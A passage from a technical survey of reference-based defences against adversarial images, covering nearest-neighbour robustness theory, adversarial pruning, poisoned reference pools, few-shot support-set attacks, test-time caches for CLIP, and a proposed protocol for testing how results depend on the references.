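Suppose 90% of the examples in a region belong to class A and 10% to class B, and $k$ is 3. The probability that three neighbours are all Bs is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. With enough data, even a tiny area around the input contains thousands of separate groups of three. At least one is probably all B, and the attacker only has to move the input into the middle of it. More data therefore makes the classifier easier to fool. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because with $k=1$ it would settle at 82% in this region, not far below the best possible 90%.

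The classifier becomes more robust if $k$ grows with the data. Wang and colleagues compare it with the Bayes optimal classifier, which always predicts the more likely class. They prove that the nearest-neighbour classifier becomes robust in the same places if $k$ is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{d\,n\log n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of dimensions. With that many neighbours, the vote is close to the true proportions everywhere, so there are no freak groups left to exploit.

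For a billion images and the 256 search features of the web-scale defence, the formula gives about 2.3 million neighbours, whereas Dubey and colleagues used 50. The comparison is rough, because the theorem includes an unknown constant and the web-scale defence averages predicted probabilities instead of counting labels. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether $k$ has to be so large, and a small $k$ can work well inside regions where all the examples have the same label.

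### Removing examples that are too close to another class

A defender can try to create such regions by cleaning the pool. Wang and colleagues keep $k=1$ but first compare each example with its $3\log(2n/\delta)/\Delta^2$ nearest neighbours. With 2,000 examples and their experimental settings ($\Delta=0.45$, $\delta=0.1$), that is about 157 neighbours, and more than 95% of them must agree for their label to count as reliable. The algorithm keeps every example whose own label matches this reliable label and the reliable labels of all examples within a distance $r$. It then keeps as many of the other examples as it can while leaving those with opposite labels more than $r$ apart.

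This beat the ordinary one-neighbour classifier at every attack size on a two-dimensional synthetic dataset and on classifying abalones by age. On images of the digits 1 and 7, it did slightly worse against small perturbations and better against large ones. The digit images have 784 dimensions and only 2,000 training examples, and the theory predicts a smaller benefit when data are sparse.

Adversarial pruning, which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, does not include the check for trusted labels. It removes as few examples as possible so that any two remaining examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. If an input is identical to one of these examples, perturbing it by less than $r$ leaves it closer to that example than to any example of another class, but other inputs have no such guarantee.

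In this example, five labelled points lie on a line and $r=1$, so points with opposite labels must be at least 2 apart. The B at position 3 is too close to the As at 2 and 4, and removing it resolves both conflicts. The table shows how far an attacker must move each point to change its one-nearest-neighbour prediction.

| Position | Label | Distance before pruning | Distance after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
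| 0 | A | 2.5 | 6 |
| 2 | A | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3 | B | 0.5 | already wrong |
| 4 | A | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8 | B | 2 | 2 |

If these five points are also the test inputs, pruning lowers clean accuracy from 100% to 80% and raises robust accuracy at a budget of 1 from 40% to 80%. Removing the B at position 3 does no harm if it was a mislabelled A, but if inputs at that position really are Bs, the classifier now gets all of them wrong. Pruning can't distinguish the two cases. Voting among three neighbours has a similar effect without removing anything, since the As at 2 and 4 outvote the B between them.

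A larger $r$ can do more damage. At $r=2.5$, the A at 4 and the B at 8 are also too close, so the rule must remove one of them as well as the B at 3, but it doesn't specify which. Both classes stay in the pool if the A is removed, but if the B is removed, only As remain and the classifier predicts A for everything.

Yang and colleagues found both effects on real data. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1, measured perturbations by the largest change to any feature, and used an attack that finds the smallest successful perturbation exactly. The table gives their results for one neighbour and $r=0.3$.

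| Dataset | Examples kept | Clean accuracy, before and after | Average robustness radius, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourclass (2 features) | 453 of 662 | 100% / 75.0% | 0.090 / 0.278 |
| Diabetes | 379 of 568 | 69.5% / 66.0% | 0.035 / 0.164 |
| Cancer | 473 of 483 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 0.137 / 0.193 |
| Two types of clothing | 7,348 of 12,000 | 80.0% / 76.5% | 0.029 / 0.075 |

Each accuracy comes from 200 test examples, so the drops of 3.5 points could be due to chance, but the 25-point drop on Fourclass could not. The radius is averaged over 100 examples that the classifier gets right, so it excludes any that the classifier gets wrong because of pruning. At $r=0.5$, pruning kept 6,000 of the 12,000 clothing images, the size of one class, and accuracy fell to 49.5%.

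Yang and colleagues describe pruning as an approximation of the classifier with the highest possible astuteness, but they do not prove that it reaches that astuteness. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that it does as the amount of data grows without limit.

These results use distances between examples in the same space as the perturbation. The image defences mostly compare features, and a small change to the pixels can move the features a long way. If a network can move features by up to $C$ times the size of the pixel change, references $2r$ apart in feature space guarantee protection only against pixel changes below $r/C$, and $C$ can be very large. Nobody seems to have tried adversarial pruning on the reference pool of an image defence. However, the 2022 attack on DkNN fits the theory, because images surrounded by references of their own class survived far more often.

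### Does every class need enough references?

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence, although it cleans poisoned training data, where an attacker has planted altered examples, rather than defending a model at prediction time. It too relies on a small reference set, of images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. It estimates a label for each remaining image by averaging the references' labels, weighted by similarity. Zhao and Cho's retrieval network uses a similar average, but of the references' features. The weights in *SAGE* are proportional to $e^{\tau\cos(z,r_j)}$, where the learned number $\tau$ controls how strongly the average favours the most similar references.

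Han and colleagues trained the feature network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. In each training step, the network had to predict the classes of some images from a group of reference images. They tried four group sizes:

| References in training | Learned $\tau$ | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.00 | 51.7% |
| 100 | 1.29 | 63.9% |
| 200 | 3.53 | 73.5% |
| 500 | 2.02 | 68.7% |

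They attribute this to class coverage. A group of 22 images covers only about a fifth of the classes, so most images have no reference of their own class. Similarity is then a poor basis for weighting references, and training pushes $\tau$ towards zero, which gives them all nearly equal weight.

Class coverage is a good explanation for the first row but not for the rest. The method draws the same number of images from every class, so 100 references should already cover them all, yet accuracy is almost 10 points lower than with 200. Coverage also can't explain why 500 references do worse than 200. The paper gives one accuracy result per size, with no repeat runs.

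The table also doesn't show how many references a system needs at test time. A system with only 22 references could predict at most 22 of the 100 classes, so its accuracy could not exceed 22%. The test must therefore have used more references than the training did.

An experiment by Han and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They kept the trained network fixed and changed only how they chose the verified clean images used to clean CIFAR-10. With equal numbers from every class, the method wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images. With a random selection, it wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 and needed more verified poisoned images to find as many of the remaining poisoned ones. (The paper's main results imply about 350 to 510 wrongly removed images for the same three attacks, still far fewer than with random selection.) An image from a class with no clean reference has no similar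 image to show that it is clean, much like an input whose class is missing from a defence's pool.

### Mislabelled and planted references

Pruning and balanced sampling can't guarantee that the references are genuine. Ordinary labelling mistakes matter most when a defence uses few references. If 1% of the labels in RobustQuote's pool were wrong, a draw of one image for each of ten classes would include a mislabelled image about 10% of the time, and the defence would use that image for every input in the batch. In DkNN, the same error rate would add, on average, less than one wrong vote among the 75 votes at each layer. The web-scale defence uses no human labels.

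Planted images are more dangerous because an attacker can concentrate them around the image they plan to submit. Suppose an attacker makes 50 slightly different versions of an adversarial image, all of which ResNet-50 confidently misclassifies, and posts them online with a suitable hashtag. If the defender collects them, they become the nearest neighbours of any further version the attacker submits, and their stored predictions all support the wrong class. This holds even if they make up only 0.000005% of a database of a billion images. Removing near-duplicates from the database would stop this crude attack, but there seems to be no published test of it or of subtler versions.

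Planting that many images is realistic. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 images (0.01%) in a collection of 400 million web images by buying expired domain names. Checking the pool by eye may not help. In another study they cite, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images with subtly altered content and unchanged labels.

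That study also tested five methods that clean training data using a supposedly clean set. All five did badly even when less than 1% of this set was poisoned, and a single poisoned image among 100 made one of them worse than a random baseline.

SAGE could perhaps clean a reference pool too. Starting from 20 verified clean images and 2 verified poisoned ones, it found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, for three types of attack. Between a third and a half of the roughly 770 to 1,000 images it removed were clean. A simpler rule, which removes an image if its label differs from its neighbours' labels, found at most 219 of the 500. But Han and colleagues didn't test SAGE with a poisoned image among the supposedly clean references.

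### An attack on the examples behind a few-shot classifier

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, attacked references directly. The labelled images behind a few-shot classifier are called its support set, and altering them can affect every later prediction, even if nobody touches the inputs. The attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

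$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x^*,\,g(x+\delta,\,y)),\,y^*\big)$$

where $g$ builds the classifier from the support images $x$ and their labels $y$, and $x^*$ and $y^*$ are other images and labels that the attacker uses to measure the damage. The attack optimises all the altered images together, so they can reinforce each other.

Oldewage and colleagues tested a classifier that compares inputs with class prototypes, on a varied collection of image datasets. The attacker knew the whole system and altered 20% of the support images, using 100 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.05. The researchers then measured accuracy on up to 50 groups of images that the attack had not used. The attack was still highly effective on these, and the researchers report that such attacks can make predictions worse than chance.

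The attack lost much of its effect when Oldewage and colleagues moved the altered images to a slightly different feature network, even with half the support set altered and a budget of 0.3. Keeping the feature network private may therefore help. However, the attack transferred better when the attacker first relabelled the support images with the target's predictions, which requires only submitting the images and reading the answers. According to *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021), an earlier attack doesn't need even that feedback, because it measures the damage on the support images themselves.

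A poisoned reference should do less harm to a defence with a pull strength below 1, but nobody seems to have measured how much less.

### Caches that anyone can write to

Some systems for CLIP fill their reference set from the images that users submit. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system, which keeps a fixed-size cache for each class. The system labels each new image with CLIP's prediction and stores the image's features in that class's cache. When the cache is full, it replaces the least certain entry only if CLIP is more confident about the new image. These systems are meant to adapt CLIP to new kinds of images, not to stop attacks.

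Huang and colleagues found that such caches can perform poorly even without an attacker. On a dataset of pets, cached examples began to help only after more than 1,000 images. On Caltech101, accuracy could decline over time because wrong entries stayed in the cache and errors built up.

Attackers could also exploit the rule for admitting images, because it favours confident predictions and an adversarial image can produce a very confident wrong one. Such an image could displace clean entries and stay in the cache for a long time.

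Huang and colleagues replace the cache with one running prototype per class, $P\leftarrow(1-\beta)P+\beta z$, where $z$ is the new image's features and $\beta$ rises with CLIP's confidence in the class. This limits the effect of any single image, but many images together can still shift the prototype. If $\beta$ were 0.01, 100 consecutive images from an attacker would make up 63% of it. Their tests don't include an attacker. On clean images, their method averaged 69.4% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 68.0% for a well-known cache method and 65.6% for CLIP alone.

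Attacks through user traffic work on a related type of system, which updates a shared model's weights from each batch of inputs. Nguyen and Nguyen (*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, 2026) made such models give a chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time for images with a particular trigger pattern, while predictions for other images looked normal.

Ma, Li and Xiang (2025) propose a countermeasure in *PTTA*, also for models that adapt to incoming images. Existing methods usually discard images that would harm the adaptation. PTTA instead looks up benign images that would have the opposite effect on the objective and blends them with the harmful ones, to counteract the harmful changes to the model's weights. Ma and colleagues report better accuracy on several tasks, including defence against adversarial images. But the method could fail if an attacker has corrupted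 the images it chooses from.

A simpler precaution is to keep user images out of the reference set until someone has checked them. The defence can then no longer adapt immediately, but nobody can change the references just by submitting an image.

### How to test dependence on the references

Studies of reference-based defences rarely report how much their results depend on the references. The procedure below would measure this dependence. Published studies already follow some of its steps, and the others are proposals.

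| Step | Published practice | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the pool before testing | Lemarchant and colleagues set reference images aside before training | Publishing the exact pool |
| Repeat over independent draws and pools | Khan and Krawczyk used three random seeds | Repeating with separate pools |
| Report the mean, spread and worst draw | Han and colleagues give means and spreads over 20 poisoned datasets; Agarwal and colleagues searched for the worst few-shot examples | Reporting all three for both clean and robust accuracy |
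| Count inputs that are correct on every draw | None found | The whole step |
| Vary size, source and class coverage one at a time | Dubey and colleagues varied size alone; Han and colleagues varied class balance alone | Testing all three on one defence |
| Compare with the same base model without references | Yang and colleagues, Lemarchant and colleagues, and Croce and colleagues | None |
| Contaminate a known share of the pool | Oldewage and colleagues, for few-shot classifiers | Doing this for an image defence |

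Fixing the reference pool before testing stops researchers from trying several and reporting the best. If they need to choose between pools, they can use separate validation images. Every random draw of references should then be tested on the same images, so that any difference in clean accuracy comes from the references. A defence that always retrieves the same neighbours has no random draws to repeat, but researchers can split its database into separate pools of equal size and test each one.

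When a defence draws its references at random, researchers should first measure its robust accuracy against an attack optimised over the average of many draws, using new draws for the defence. They should then measure it against an attacker who knows which references are drawn each time. The difference between the two results shows how much the protection depends on keeping the draw secret.

The worst result is more informative when a test uses more draws. If 5% of draws are bad, a test with 20 draws has a 36% chance of including none of them, and it takes 59 draws to bring that chance below 5%. Random sampling will still miss very rare failures, so researchers could also search for the worst references, as Agarwal and colleagues did for few-shot learning.

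Unlike mean accuracy, a count of the inputs classified correctly on every draw of references shows how exposed the defence is to an attacker who can retry. The count can only fall as draws are added, so it means little unless the number of draws is also reported.

Researchers can test the effect of size alone by taking smaller and smaller random subsets of one pool while keeping the class proportions the same. They can test the effect of the source by comparing pools from different sources with equal size and class proportions. They can test coverage by removing one class and adding images from the others to keep the total constant. They should report accuracy on the missing class separately, since overall accuracy can hide the loss.

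For defences that retrieve neighbours, it would also help to know when the search fails. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana, 2025) defines a retrieval's robustness radius as the largest perturbation that never changes the $k$ nearest neighbours. This is stricter than a classifier needs, since swapping one picture of a dog for another does no harm. It would be more useful to measure the smallest perturbation that changes the neighbours' majority class.

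The comparison with the base model should give the results themselves as well as the improvement. Yang and colleagues score a defence by dividing the average perturbation needed to fool it by the average needed without it. Pruning scores 4.7 on the diabetes data and 1.4 on the cancer data, yet the pruned cancer classifier is harder to fool, needing an average perturbation of 0.193 compared with 0.164 for the diabetes classifier. The base model should also have the same training and, in a second comparison, a similar amount of computation at prediction time. This matters because the crop ensemble nearly matched the web-scale defence.

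To test for contamination, researchers could replace 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the reference pool with randomly mislabelled images, then repeat the test with the same number of images planted near particular inputs. Random errors should do little harm to a defence that averages many references, so only the second test would show whether an attacker can defeat the averaging.
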